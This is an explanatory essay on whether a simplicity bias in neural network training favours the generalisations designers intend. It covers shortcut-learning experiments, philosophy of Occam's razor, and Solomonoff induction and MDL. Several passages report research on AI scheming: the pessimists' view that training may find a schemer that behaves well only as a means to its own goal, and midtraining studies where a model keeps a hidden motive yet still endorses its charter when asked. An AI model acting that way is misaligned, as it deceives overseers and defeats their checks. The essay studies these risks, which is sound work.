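# Does a simplicity prior favour the generalisations we want from trained AI systems?

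## What does the question ask, and why does the training data not settle it?

A simplicity prior gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability than complicated ones before any data come in. The idea is old in statistics and the philosophy of science. It matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, because many internal solutions can fit the same training data but behave differently on new inputs. Alignment researchers often say that training produces the simplest of those solutions. Some find this reassuring because the intended behaviour may be the simplest, while others worry that something worse may be simpler still.

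The systems in question are neural networks. A network consists of many small processing units arranged in layers, and each connection between two units has a number called its weight. The network takes in an image or a piece of text as a list of numbers, which the layers multiply and add to produce an answer. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them when the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

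The loss is a number that measures how bad the mistakes are. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. For example, a network might have a single weight, w, which multiplies the input. The input is 2 and the right answer is 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, the error is 4, and the loss (here the error squared) is 16. The slope of the loss at that point is −16, so raising w lowers the loss. A step of one tenth of the slope takes w to 2.6, the output to 5.2 and the loss to 0.64. A few more steps bring w very close to 3. Training a large model uses the same procedure with billions of weights and an enormous number of examples.

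Those examples come from some source, such as photographs on the web or conversations that contractors wrote. The training distribution is the range of things that source produces and how often it produces each. An input is outside the distribution if the source would almost never have produced it. Examples are an X-ray for a model trained only on holiday photographs, or a decision about real money for a model trained only on exercises. Low loss on the training examples usually means low loss on new inputs of the same kind, but it does not guarantee low loss on other kinds of input.

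### Colour and shape

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), alignment researcher Evan Hubinger imagines a classifier trained to separate blue items of one shape from red items of another. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both fit this training set perfectly. The two rules disagree on every item once the colours are swapped, but more training data of the original kind would never have distinguished them. Hubinger reports that the network "always" goes by colour.

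Ajeya Cotra (2021) gave an earlier version of this example, using red objects called "thneebs", in a guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog *Cold Takes*. Most people expect a thneeb of another colour to still be a thneeb, because they treat shape as what defines an object. A network would likely pick the red object of the wrong shape instead. Cotra argues that the network has made no logical error. The training process has different starting assumptions from ours, and we can't prove that ours are correct. If the designers wanted a shape detector, the shape rule is the intended generalisation and the colour rule is a rival solution, but the labels don't record what the designers wanted.

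A toy calculation shows how something other than the labels can determine which rule a network learns. Suppose colour is a number c and shape is a number s, each +1 for the first class and −1 for the second. The network computes w₁c + w₂s, and the correct output is +1 or −1. In training c and s are always equal, so every pair of weights that adds up to 1 has zero loss. The pair (1, 0) is the pure colour rule, (0, 1) is the pure shape rule, and there are infinitely many mixtures. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally, to 0.5 each, and the network's output for the swapped items is 0, which favours neither class.

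Suppose instead that colour has a stronger signal, ±3, while shape stays at ±1 and the labels stay the same. Each step now raises w₁ three times as much as w₂, and training settles at weights of 0.3 and 0.1. Colour supplies 0.9 of the output and shape 0.1, so the output follows colour on every swapped item.

Experiments on real networks support the tendency Hubinger describes, though "always" is too strong. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets of simple drawn objects in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They tested the networks on objects whose cues pointed to different labels. Three quite different kinds of network scored near 100% when colour counted as the right answer. For two of the three, accuracy on every other cue fell to one in three, which is the result of relying only on colour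 when there are three classes. The ranking of the cues held across ten random starting points. When colour was removed as a cue, the networks favoured size.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, had found a similar order, with colour first, then shape, then texture. They also found this order before training, when the network's weights were still random and colour was the easiest of the three features to read off it.

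But in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) trained an image classifier on artificial shapes, colours and textures, and found that its preference for a feature rose with the number of pixels the feature took up. Once they controlled for pixel count and noise, the classifier preferred no type of feature. When they made the large features small and the small ones large, the preference reversed, much as the toy calculation suggests. The preference also depends on what the network is for. According to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), networks for ordinary computer vision rely mostly on shape, while networks for remote sensing are strongly sensitive to texture. So the preference for colour is specific to particular images and training set-ups. The underdetermination is more general, because the training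 labels do not determine which rule a network learns in any of these cases.

### The same gap in language models

With language models, the competing rules can be motives. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on different sets of documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences by affordability, the other by pro-American values. Both copies were then given the same fine-tuning, a later and shorter round of training, on preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions in politics. The cheese data were the same for both copies, so they can't explain the difference.

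Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested a similar set-up more severely in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their model assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a seven-clause charter or by maximising profit. In the fine-tuning examples, both motives always lead to the same choice of ship. In later cases where the motives led to different choices, a model trained earlier on descriptions of charter-following dispatchers followed the charter 90% of the time, and a model trained earlier on descriptions of profit-maximisers took the profitable option 92% of the time.

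Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with examples that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46%. The charter model still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before, so asking it would not have exposed the change.

These experiments show that something besides the fine-tuning data decides between motives, and that for a language model this includes everything it learned earlier. They don't show that simplicity is the deciding factor. A bias towards profit, which is one criterion rather than seven clauses, could explain the unequal drops, but so could other things.

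### Priors and inductive bias

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one rule over another when both fit the training data. Given the numbers 2, 4, 6, most people expect 8 next, following the rule 2n, where n is the position in the sequence. But the rule 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3) also gives 2, 4, 6, and then 14. The three numbers fit both rules, so a learner with no inductive bias would have no reason to prefer either. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), an essay on a theory once meant to supply a universal method of prediction, argues that every learning method has restrictive assumptions of this kind. Which data those assumptions suit remains an open question.

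The assumptions need not be hard limits. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes "soft inductive biases", in which the learner can represent a huge range of rules, including complicated ones, but favours the simpler ones that agree with the data. This is roughly what people mean by a simplicity prior in a neural network.

Bayesian inference represents such a preference as a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before the data are taken into account. The likelihood is the probability of the data if a given hypothesis is true. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each hypothesis, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data.

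Suppose the prior is 0.8 for the colour rule and 0.2 for the shape rule, and each rule allows for one wrong label in a hundred. On an ordinary training item, both rules give the correct label a probability of 0.99, so the likelihoods cancel and the posterior stays at 0.8 to 0.2, even after a million such items. Now suppose the data also include one item with swapped colours, labelled by shape. The colour rule gives that label a probability of 0.01, and the shape rule gives it 0.99. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.008 and 0.198, so the probability of the colour rule falls to about 4% and that of the shape rule rises to about 96%.

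The charter experiment is much like this. More than 8,000 examples did not distinguish between the possible motives, and the 164 that did changed the model a great deal. The comparison is loose, since gradient descent does not do this calculation, but it explains why designers can't rely on the quantity of data alone. They need examples on which the intended generalisation and its rivals disagree. These are hard to produce safely for some of the situations that worry people most, like those where a model could cause a catastrophe. Without them, the inductive bias has to determine which generalisation the model learns.

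### Three claims

Discussions of whether simplicity helps alignment tend to run three claims together:

- (a) Training prefers solutions that are simple in some sense.
- (b) The intended generalisation is simpler than its rivals in that same sense.
- (c) Simpler theories are more likely to be true.

The hopeful argument needs both (a) and (b). If training favours simple solutions, and the designers' intended solution is the simplest that fits the data, then training will tend to find it even when other solutions also fit. The forum post *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?* gives an example. A future voice assistant asked for a story could copy one from the internet, or kidnap a great author and force them to write one. The post suggests that the assistant will copy, because instructions for copying are much shorter.

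*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) offers a more technical version as a conjecture. Human feedback contains errors, and fitting every error takes a more complicated rule than fitting what the humans meant. A language model that already has strong concepts of the relevant properties might therefore smooth out the errors. Cotra attributes a similar hope to optimists about alignment. If training rewards honest answers where people can check them, the easiest model for it to find may be one that answers honestly everywhere.

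None of this works unless "simple" means the same thing in (a) and (b), and it's easy to switch meanings by accident. In English, "sort by colour" and "sort by shape" are equally short. Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest network, within one family of designs, that could learn each rule with under 1% error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, mostly weights) and shape took about 17,600. Someone who judged (b) by the length of the English sentence would have called the rules equally simple, but the networks in the experiment did not behave as if they were. The voice-assistant post acknowledges the same problem, since the request "tell me a story" has the same length whichever way the assistant carries it out. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls discussions of simplicity in this area "often problematically vague", which seems fair.

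Claim (c) is Occam's razor, a philosophical principle about the world. (Philosophers also disagree about whether a simple theory is one with few and concise principles or one that posits few kinds of thing.) Claims (a) and (c) are independent, since a learner might not favour simple rules in a world with simple laws, or might favour them in a world where they mislead. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explicitly separates two steps in the usual explanation of neural networks' success, first that the networks have a bias towards simplicity and then that this bias is a good one. The gap between the two is even wider for goals. The colour rule sorts the red and blue shapes perfectly, so it is not a false theory of them, and it counts as a mistake only because the designers intended a shape rule.

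Pessimists and optimists both accept (a), but pessimists reject (b). If a rival solution is simpler than the intended generalisation, the same bias selects the rival. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) gives a common example from image recognition, where a preference for simple functions can be "a curse". A classifier can use water in the background as a shortcut to the label, and it does well until the animal appears on land. Cotra's pessimists expect something much worse. They think the easiest well-performing model for training to find is a schemer, which behaves well in training as a means to a goal of its own. On their view, the honest, helpful model is harder to find, just as a classifier that uses the animal's shape can be harder to find than one that uses the water.

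Evidence for (a) alone can't settle the dispute, because a stronger preference for simple solutions makes the hopeful outcome more likely if (b) is true and the bad outcome more likely if (b) is false.

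## What do philosophers mean by simplicity, and why would it be a guide to truth?

Claim (c), that simpler theories are more likely to be true, is a version of Occam's razor. The razor is named after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century friar, but the usual wording, "do not multiply entities beyond necessity", is not his. Krizek (2017), in *Ockham's razor and the interpretations of quantum mechanics*, translates one of Ockham's own versions as "It is pointless to do with more what can be done with fewer". Krizek thinks Ockham meant fewer symbols in our descriptions of the world, whereas most philosophers who use the razor today mean fewer things in the world.

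### Fewer principles or fewer things

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, Alan Baker distinguishes syntactic simplicity, or elegance, from ontological simplicity, or parsimony. Elegance is how few and how concise a theory's basic principles are. Parsimony is how few things, or kinds of thing, must exist for the theory to be true. A theory can improve in one respect and stay the same in the other. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Simplicity*, when astronomers moved from Copernicus's model of the solar system to Kepler's, they got rid of epicycles (small circles added to the planets' paths) and free parameters. They kept all the planets, so the new model was more elegant but no more parsimonious.

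Parsimony has a fairly exact definition, which comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A theory is ontologically committed to things of some kind if it entails that they exist. One theory is less parsimonious than another if it has all the other's commitments and some extra ones. For example, physics plus the statement that unicorns exist is less parsimonious than physics alone. In most real disputes, each theory is committed to something that its rival isn't, so the definition doesn't rank them.

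It also matters whether one counts kinds or individuals. Suppose some animals have damaged a lawn. Blaming twelve rabbits assumes fewer kinds of animal (qualitative parsimony), while blaming one deer and three rabbits assumes fewer individuals (quantitative parsimony). Philosophers usually mean kinds. David Lewis, who believed that countless other possible worlds are as real as ours, approved of economy in kinds but saw "no presumption whatever in favour of quantitative parsimony". This view suited his theory, because he took the other worlds to be the same kind of thing as our own. But it is hard to decide what counts as a kind. A new form of matter surely needs more evidence than a new subspecies of spider, though each adds one to the count.

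Scientists do seem to care how many individual things a theory posits. In the 1930s, physicists found that when certain radioactive atoms emit an electron, half a unit of spin (a property of particles, loosely like rotation) goes missing. They proposed that a single unseen particle, the neutrino, carries it away. Ten particles with a twentieth of a unit each would have accounted for the missing half just as well. But no experiment had ever found a twentieth of a unit missing, and Baker suggests that the one-particle hypothesis explains this better, because it doesn't require any particle to have so little spin. The ten-particle hypothesis needs a further law that the particles always come in tens, which makes the theory less elegant as well.

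Jonathan Schaffer, a metaphysician, would count only fundamental entities when judging a theory's simplicity, meaning those that don't depend on anything else for their existence. He calls this rule the Laser. *Do not revise Ockham's razor without necessity* (Baron and Tallant, 2018) describes the thought experiment behind it. Esther has a successful theory with 100 types of fundamental particle. Feng then discovers that 10 types of string, in various combinations, make up all 100. Feng's theory looks like clear progress, but it has 110 types of entity in total, so a razor that counts everything favours Esther's. The Laser favours Feng's theory because it has only 10 fundamental types to Esther's 100.

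Baron and Tallant reply that Feng's theory is also deeper and more unified, which can outweigh its ten extra types. They also object that scientists try to posit fewer things even when those things aren't fundamental. For example, Avogadro wanted to know why two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen make two volumes of steam, when one would have been the natural guess. He supposed that each particle of hydrogen or oxygen is a pair of atoms. Four atoms of half the weight, or 1,024 much lighter ones, would have fitted the measurements equally well. Two seems clearly the best choice, but no metaphysical theory known to Baron and Tallant treats atoms as fundamental, so the Laser gives no reason to prefer it. They concede that 1,024 is a bad hypothesis partly because it is arbitrary, but it's hard to believe that the number of atoms has nothing to do with it.

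### Neptune and the many worlds

Elegance (simple principles) and parsimony (few entities) often conflict, because adding an entity can keep the principles simple. Quine's terms for the two sides of this trade-off are ontology, the things a theory is committed to, and ideology, roughly the concepts and principles that describe them. In the nineteenth century, Uranus was not moving as the laws of celestial mechanics predicted, given the planets then known. Astronomers could have complicated the laws, but Urbain Le Verrier instead proposed another planet, Neptune, whose pull would account for the discrepancies. His proposal kept the laws unchanged but added a body that nobody had yet observed directly.

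The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics involves the same trade on an enormous scale. Quantum mechanics describes the state of a system with a mathematical object called the wave function, which changes smoothly according to an equation. After a measurement, the wave function generally contains several results at once, but an observer sees only one. Textbook quantum mechanics therefore adds a law, the collapse postulate, which says that the wave function jumps at random to a single result. Hugh Everett dropped that law, so in his interpretation every result occurs, each in its own world, and the observer in each world sees only the result that occurred there.

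Critics of the many-worlds interpretation consider its many unobservable worlds an extreme violation of Occam's razor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, one can reasonably answer that we shouldn't multiply laws beyond necessity either, and that many-worlds is the most economical theory by this standard. It keeps the laws of standard quantum theory except for collapse. The rival Bohmian mechanics also does without collapse, but it adds particle trajectories and special laws for them.

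*Classical Many-Worlds Interpretation* (2024) shows that the counting argument has an absurd consequence. If a smaller world were always simpler, we should believe that space ends just outside the solar system and that vibrations at the edge produce the light we attribute to distant stars. That universe contains far less than ours, but its physics is more complicated, because the ordinary laws have to stop at the boundary and new ones have to reproduce the effects of everything we think lies beyond it.

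How much the extra worlds count against the theory's simplicity depends on what we count. They count heavily against it if we count individuals, but only a little if we count kinds, since they are more of the same. They might not count at all under Schaffer's Laser, which counts only fundamental entities, if the wave function is fundamental and the worlds are only patterns in it. Blackshaw and Franklin (2026), in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, note that the modern version of the theory depends on an ontology of patterns, and that this remains controversial.

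The theory's elegance is also disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Hemmo and Shenker agree that its postulates are economical but argue that these postulates can't explain our experience on their own. If they're right, a fair comparison must include whatever we add to connect the wave function with experience, such as a rule for assigning probabilities to results that all occur.

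### Believing a theory and working with it

According to the epistemic razor, it is rational to believe the simpler of two theories, other things being equal, because it is more likely to be true. According to the methodological razor, it is rational to adopt the simpler one as a working theory. An engineer might use a simple theory because it makes the calculations easier, without having an opinion on whether it is true. Elegance has obvious practical benefits of this sort, but parsimony often doesn't, since positing an extra entity, such as Neptune, can make the calculations easier. Claim (c) is the epistemic razor, so the convenience of simple theories doesn't support it.

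The philosopher of science Elliott Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, also distinguishes between a razor of silence and a razor of denial. If cause A is enough to explain an event, someone applying the razor of silence asserts A and leaves open whether B was also at work, while someone applying the razor of denial asserts A and denies that B was at work. Neither "A and B" nor "A and not B" can be more probable than A alone. For example, adding unicorns to quantum mechanics makes for a less probable theory, and so does adding the claim that there are no unicorns, if only slightly. The probability axioms therefore support agnosticism about superfluous things, and denying that they exist requires some other argument.

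### Is there a general reason to trust the razor?

*Occam's Razor* (2016), a page from an online notebook, accepts that practically everyone prefers simple theories but doubts that the preference has anything to recommend it. Richard Swinburne, a philosopher of religion, disagrees. He calls it an "ultimate a priori epistemic principle" that simplicity is evidence for truth, meaning that we know it without help from experience and can't derive it from anything more basic. Sober reports that Newton, in an unpublished manuscript, did base his principles of parsimony on something more basic, God's creation of the laws of nature. Few philosophers would now be satisfied with that justification. Without it, Baker complains, an a priori defence of the razor can be difficult to tell from no defence at all, and it gives a sceptic no reason to change their mind.

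Others argue that scientists prefer simple theories and science has been very good at finding truths, so the preference probably helps. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, warns that this argument may be circular. If our reason for thinking science has found truths is that this is the simplest explanation of its accurate predictions, we are already assuming that simplicity is a guide to truth. The argument also doesn't explain why preferring simple theories would help.

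A fair test of parsimony needs a theory that is more parsimonious than its rival but not clearly better in other ways. Einstein's special relativity, the favourite example, does not meet this condition. It dropped the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, but it was also more unified than the theory it replaced.

Baker finds a better case in biogeography, the study of where species live. In 1761 the French naturalist Buffon proposed that areas separated by natural barriers have distinct species. Madeira is an exception. According to Baron and Tallant, it shares 40% of its native species with mainland North Africa, despite 400 miles of ocean between them. Darwin and Wallace explained both the rule and its exceptions by dispersal and natural selection. Species gradually spread into new areas and evolve apart, and occasionally wind, a current or floating ice carries some of them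 across a barrier. Their opponents proposed that land bridges had once connected the separated areas. In the 1950s Croizat argued instead that the land had moved and new barriers had split up existing populations. Critics complained that both theories relied on invented geography to deal with each new anomaly.

Scientists did use the razor here, and it led them to the wrong theory. Baron and Tallant write that evidence gathered after the 1950s established Croizat's tectonic theory over dispersal. The episode still gives some support to the methodological razor, because there was no independent evidence for moving continents at the time and dispersal was a sensible working theory. It gives very little support to the epistemic razor, although one failure can't show that parsimony misleads more often than it helps.

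Tectonic plates are also an awkward example for Baron and Tallant, who use them against Schaffer. Plates aren't fundamental, so the Laser gives no reason to object to them, whereas scientists did object. But Baron and Tallant's premise is that a principle of theory choice shouldn't conflict with the successes of science, and the objection to plates wasn't a success. Avogadro's atoms are a better example for their argument.

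Sober has long argued that parsimony has no general justification. He thinks that whether an appeal to it is reasonable depends on the facts of the particular subject, and that the facts that justify it in one subject may be irrelevant in another. For example, biologists infer that the common ancestor of all birds had wings, since otherwise wings would have had to evolve many separate times. This is a good inference if wings rarely evolve, which we can't learn from logic alone. Baker discusses a thought experiment that suggests something similar. If all the basic constituents of the universe came in pairs, scientists might well learn to prefer hypotheses that posit pairs.

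Even within one subject, people can disagree about which theory is simpler. Chimpanzees learn to reach for food in ways that a watching experimenter can't see. They may have beliefs about what the experimenter sees, or they may only have learned how experimenters behave. Sceptics consider the behavioural explanation more parsimonious because it doesn't require an extra mental ability. Their opponents point out that it needs a different story for each experiment, while the explanation based on beliefs covers them all. Sober concludes that different notions of parsimony can favour different theories.

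If Sober is right, we could in principle stop talking about simplicity and appeal directly to the facts that justify it in each case. Velasco (2018), reviewing Sober's book on Ockham's razor, isn't sure we could do this without changing which inferences are good.

### Lines and parabolas

The most exact arguments for simplicity come from statistics, where the standard case is fitting a curve to data. Suppose a handful of points, measured with some error, might come from either a straight line, y = a + bx, or a parabola, y = a + bx + cx². The best parabola will fit at least as well as the best line because it has an extra adjustable parameter, c. But the closer fit may only reflect the errors, which statisticians call overfitting, and in that case the parabola will predict new points badly.

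Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler laws a higher prior. He wrote each law as a differential equation, which is an equation about rates of change, and added up the equation's order (how many times it takes a rate of change), its degree (the power to which it raises the highest of these) and the absolute values of its coefficients. If the total is k, the prior is 2⁻ᵏ. The slope of a straight line never changes, so the equation for lines is y″ = 0. It has order 2, degree 1 and one coefficient of 1, so k = 4 and the prior is 1/16. The equation for parabolas is y‴ = 0, so k = 5 and the prior is 1/32.

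Karl Popper pointed out that this contradicts the axioms of probability. A line is a parabola with c = 0, and every solution of y″ = 0 also solves y‴ = 0. The parabola family therefore includes every line, so it can't be less probable than the family of lines, just as "it's a mammal" can't be less probable than "it's a dog". Popper also recommended trying the line first, but because he thought it was less probable and so easier to refute.

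One reply is to exclude c = 0 from the parabolas. The two hypotheses are then incompatible, so the probability axioms allow the line to have the higher prior. But they don't require it, so Jeffreys still needs a reason to favour the line.

Huemer gives an argument for favouring simpler hypotheses that works even if the simple and complex hypotheses have equal priors. For any three points, there is a parabola that passes through them or as close to them as one likes. A line can do this only if the points lie on a straight line. If they do, that is evidence for the line hypothesis, because the parabola hypothesis would have fitted almost any data.

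Baron and Tallant explain the reasoning with dice. Someone rolls a die that is equally likely to have four sides or six, and it comes up 3. The probability of a 3 is 1/4 for the four-sided die and 1/6 for the six-sided one, so the probability that the die has four sides rises from 50% to 60%. The six-sided die can produce more results, so each one is less probable.

This also provides a justification for parsimony, at least in some cases. Le Verrier could adjust two things to fit the data on Uranus, the mass of the new planet and its orbit. Huemer notes that if he had proposed 83 new planets, he would have had 166 things to adjust, and a good fit would have been much less impressive. But a theory with fewer parameters doesn't always posit fewer things. A circular orbit has fewer parameters than an elliptical one, though there is one planet either way.

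Huemer also gives an example in which simplicity stops mattering. If a lamp and a computer go off at the same moment, a power cut is a better explanation than a dead bulb and a computer crash, because two separate failures would be unlikely to coincide. If the owner instead returns from six months in Hawaii to find both off, a power cut is still the simpler explanation, but two failures are now more likely. Power cuts are short, so one would have to have begun in the last few hours, while the bulb and the computer could have failed at any time in the six months. It would be odd to give the power cut a bonus for simplicity here. The example also fits Sober's view, because the answer depends on how long power cuts usually last.

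None of this determines how much accuracy to give up for a simpler curve. Statisticians have several rules for that, including the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC). Both start with log L, the logarithm of the probability of the data under the best curve in a family, and subtract a penalty for the number of parameters, k. With n data points, and leaving out a division by n that doesn't affect the ranking, the scores are:

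- AIC: log L − k
- BIC: log L − (k/2) log n

Each criterion selects the family with the highest score. With 100 data points, log n is about 4.6, so each extra parameter lowers the score by 1 under AIC and by 2.3 under BIC. If moving from the line to the parabola raises log L by 1.5, AIC selects the parabola and BIC selects the line.

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober don't regard this as a real conflict, because AIC is meant for predictive accuracy and BIC for probable truth. Forster thinks scientists mostly care about predictive accuracy, and a curve that is slightly wrong can still predict very well. In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994), he and Sober use Akaike's result to argue that data can support a choice between families of curves, which traditional accounts had left to priors or to simplicity itself. Their argument is a good reason to prefer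 fewer parameters, but it doesn't support claim (c), because it concerns prediction and doesn't assume that nature is simple. Others are less hopeful about reconciling the criteria. Thomas Kuhn held that the weight a scientist gives to simplicity is a matter of taste.

Counting parameters also misses part of what people mean by "simple". In Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas, dominant traits outnumbered recessive ones by an average of 2.98 to 1, and Mendel concluded that the true ratio was 3 to 1. A hypothesis of 2.98 to 1 would have had the same number of parameters, but 3 is a simpler number than 2.98.

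### Does the argument carry over to philosophy?

Philosophers use the razor on questions that experiments are unlikely to settle. Huemer examines two well-known cases, the arguments from parsimony for physicalism over dualism and for nominalism over realism about universals. Physicalists think that mental states are nothing over and above physical ones, which dualists deny. Realists about universals think that redness exists in addition to red things, and nominalists think that only the red things exist. Huemer considers four accounts of why parsimony is a virtue in science and finds that none of them supports either argument.

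Simplicity's success in science does little to justify relying on it in philosophy, because philosophy has nothing like the same record of agreed results and successful predictions. Whatever makes simplicity work in science may also apply in philosophy, but we can't tell from science's record what that is, so we can't check.

Another account starts from the fact that there is a simplest theory but no most complicated one. Suppose the levels of complexity are 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Their probabilities have to add up to 1, so they must eventually shrink towards zero, as in the series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. They needn't shrink at every step, so level 3 could be more probable than level 2. The argument works for theories that posit planets, since an astronomer can always propose one more planet. But the mind–body problem has only four main answers: physicalism, dualism, idealism (everything is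 mental) and neutral monism (mind and matter both come from something that is neither). The probabilities of four theories can add up to 1 whichever theory is the most probable.

A third account relies on the fact that complicated theories usually outnumber simple ones. If every level of complexity is equally likely to contain the truth, a theory gets a smaller share of the probability when its level contains more theories. Applied to mind and body, this favours dualism over physicalism, because three of the four answers, including physicalism, involve one basic kind of thing and only dualism involves two. Huemer thinks the grouping is too arbitrary to support any conclusion, including that dualism is more probable.

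Huemer considers the remaining argument, from the dice and the parabolas, the most promising of the four. It favours a simpler theory only if that theory is compatible with a narrower range of data than its rival. Whatever correlations scientists find between brain events and mental states, a dualist can propose laws that connect them, and a physicalist can adjust their view of which physical states the mental ones depend on. If nominalists can explain how some things are red without appealing to redness, they can presumably do the same for any other property, so their theory fits as wide a range of data as realism does. If they can't, the existence of red things refutes their theory.

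Huemer acknowledges that this isn't a proof. There may be a fifth account of parsimony, or other philosophical disputes to which one of the four applies. Baron and Tallant mention Tallant's attempt to defend presentism, the view that only present things exist, with the dice-style argument. But Huemer seems right about the burden of proof. Anyone who takes the razor from one subject to another, such as from scientific theories to neural networks, has to show that the reasons for trusting it still hold there.

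Baker observes that parsimony is easier to define than elegance, but philosophers have made more progress in justifying elegance. Quine's test for parsimony at least gives a clear answer when one theory's commitments include all of another's. Elegance has no equivalent test, partly because a principle that is short in one language may be very long in another. The statistical arguments for simplicity mostly concern adjustable parameters, which are a feature of a theory's principles. They extend to parsimony only when the extra things a theory posits bring extra parameters.

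## How is simplicity turned into a prior probability?

Computer scientists measure simplicity by fixing a language in advance and counting bits. The Kolmogorov complexity, K, of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string on a chosen universal machine, which is a computer that can run any other computer's programs if they are suitably translated.

The Python program print("01"*500) outputs a string of 1,000 bits in which 0 and 1 alternate. It has only 15 characters, or 120 bits at eight bits per character. A string made by flipping a coin 1,000 times almost certainly has no program much shorter than the obvious one, which quotes all 1,000 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of this length but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs with under 990 bits, and each program outputs only one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program that short. The first 1,000 binary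 digits of pi look random but have a low K, because a short program can calculate them.

The same definition works for rules, so the complexity of a classifier is the length of the shortest program that gives the same answers. Nobody can calculate K in general, because that would mean trying all the shorter programs, and some of those run forever with no reliable way to tell that they will. K also ignores running time, so a short program counts as simple even if it takes a billion years to finish.

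K formalises elegance rather than parsimony, since a very short program might generate an enormous universe. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) credits Agustín Rayo with the point that some readings of Occam's razor, such as those about ontological commitments, have nothing to do with description length.

### From program length to probability

We can turn program lengths into a prior by treating a program's bits as coin flips. The chance that the first L flips spell out a particular program of L bits is 2⁻ᴸ. The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, gives each program this weight. A program of 120 bits therefore gets 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of a program of 130 bits.

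By Kraft's inequality, the weights add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. Conversely, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, any probability distribution Q defines a code in which an outcome x takes about −log₂ Q(x) bits, so code lengths can be converted into probabilities and vice versa.

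Several programs may output the same string, so its total probability is the sum of their weights. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) restates the coding theorem, by which this total is within a constant factor of 2⁻ᴷ. The shortest program therefore accounts for at least a fixed share of the total, however long the string is.

Leon Lang's post *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* emphasises that the randomness is in the program, not the data. If the data were random bits, past bits would not help predict future ones, but a random program often produces data with a pattern. Lang also argues that many long programs may compute the same rule, and that their combined weight, unlike that of the programs for a string, has no fixed relation to 2⁻ᴷ. A random program can therefore be likely to compute a rule even if no short program computes it.

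### The regret bound

A Bayesian predictor doesn't have to choose one hypothesis. It can average the predictions of all of them. Let w(i) be the prior weight of hypothesis i, and let μᵢ(x) be the probability that hypothesis i gives to the observed sequence x. The mixture of all the hypotheses gives x the probability

ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + …

Log loss charges a predictor −log p bits when something happens to which it gave probability p, so an outcome at 1/2 costs 1 bit and an outcome at 1/4 costs 2. Over a whole sequence the charges add up to −log of the sequence's probability. The mixture's regret is the number of extra bits it pays compared with hypothesis i. *Solomonoff induction*, the 2026 essay by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, derives a limit on it in a few lines:

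- The regret is −log ξ(x) + log μᵢ(x), which equals log [μᵢ(x) / ξ(x)].
- No term in the mixture is negative, so ξ(x) is at least w(i)μᵢ(x).
- The regret is therefore at most log [1 / w(i)], which is −log w(i).

If the true hypothesis has a prior of 1/1,024, the mixture's total log loss is at most 10 bits higher than that hypothesis's, even over a billion observations. With the universal prior, the limit for each hypothesis is about K bits, where K is the length of its shortest program, so the extra loss is small when the true pattern is simple. But the proof also holds for weights that don't favour short programs.

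### Minimum description length

Since nobody can calculate K, statisticians often choose a practical code instead. The minimum description length principle (MDL) selects the model that minimises

L(model) + L(data given model),

where L is a length in bits. Suppose 1,000 coin flips include 900 heads. If the model is a fair coin, the data take 1,000 bits. If the model is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the data take about 469 bits, plus about 10 to state which of the 1,001 possible numbers of heads occurred, so the total is 479. With 510 heads, adjusting the bias saves less than a third of a bit on the data and still costs 10, so MDL selects the fair coin. Memorising the whole sequence would save nothing, because the model itself would take 1,000 bits.

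Minimising the MDL sum is the same as maximising the Bayesian posterior when each model has a prior proportional to 2 to the power of minus L(model), since taking −log turns prior times likelihood into a sum. MDL selects one model, whereas the mixture averages over them all. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) shows that a universal mixture code is at most a constant longer than a universal two-part code, because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term.

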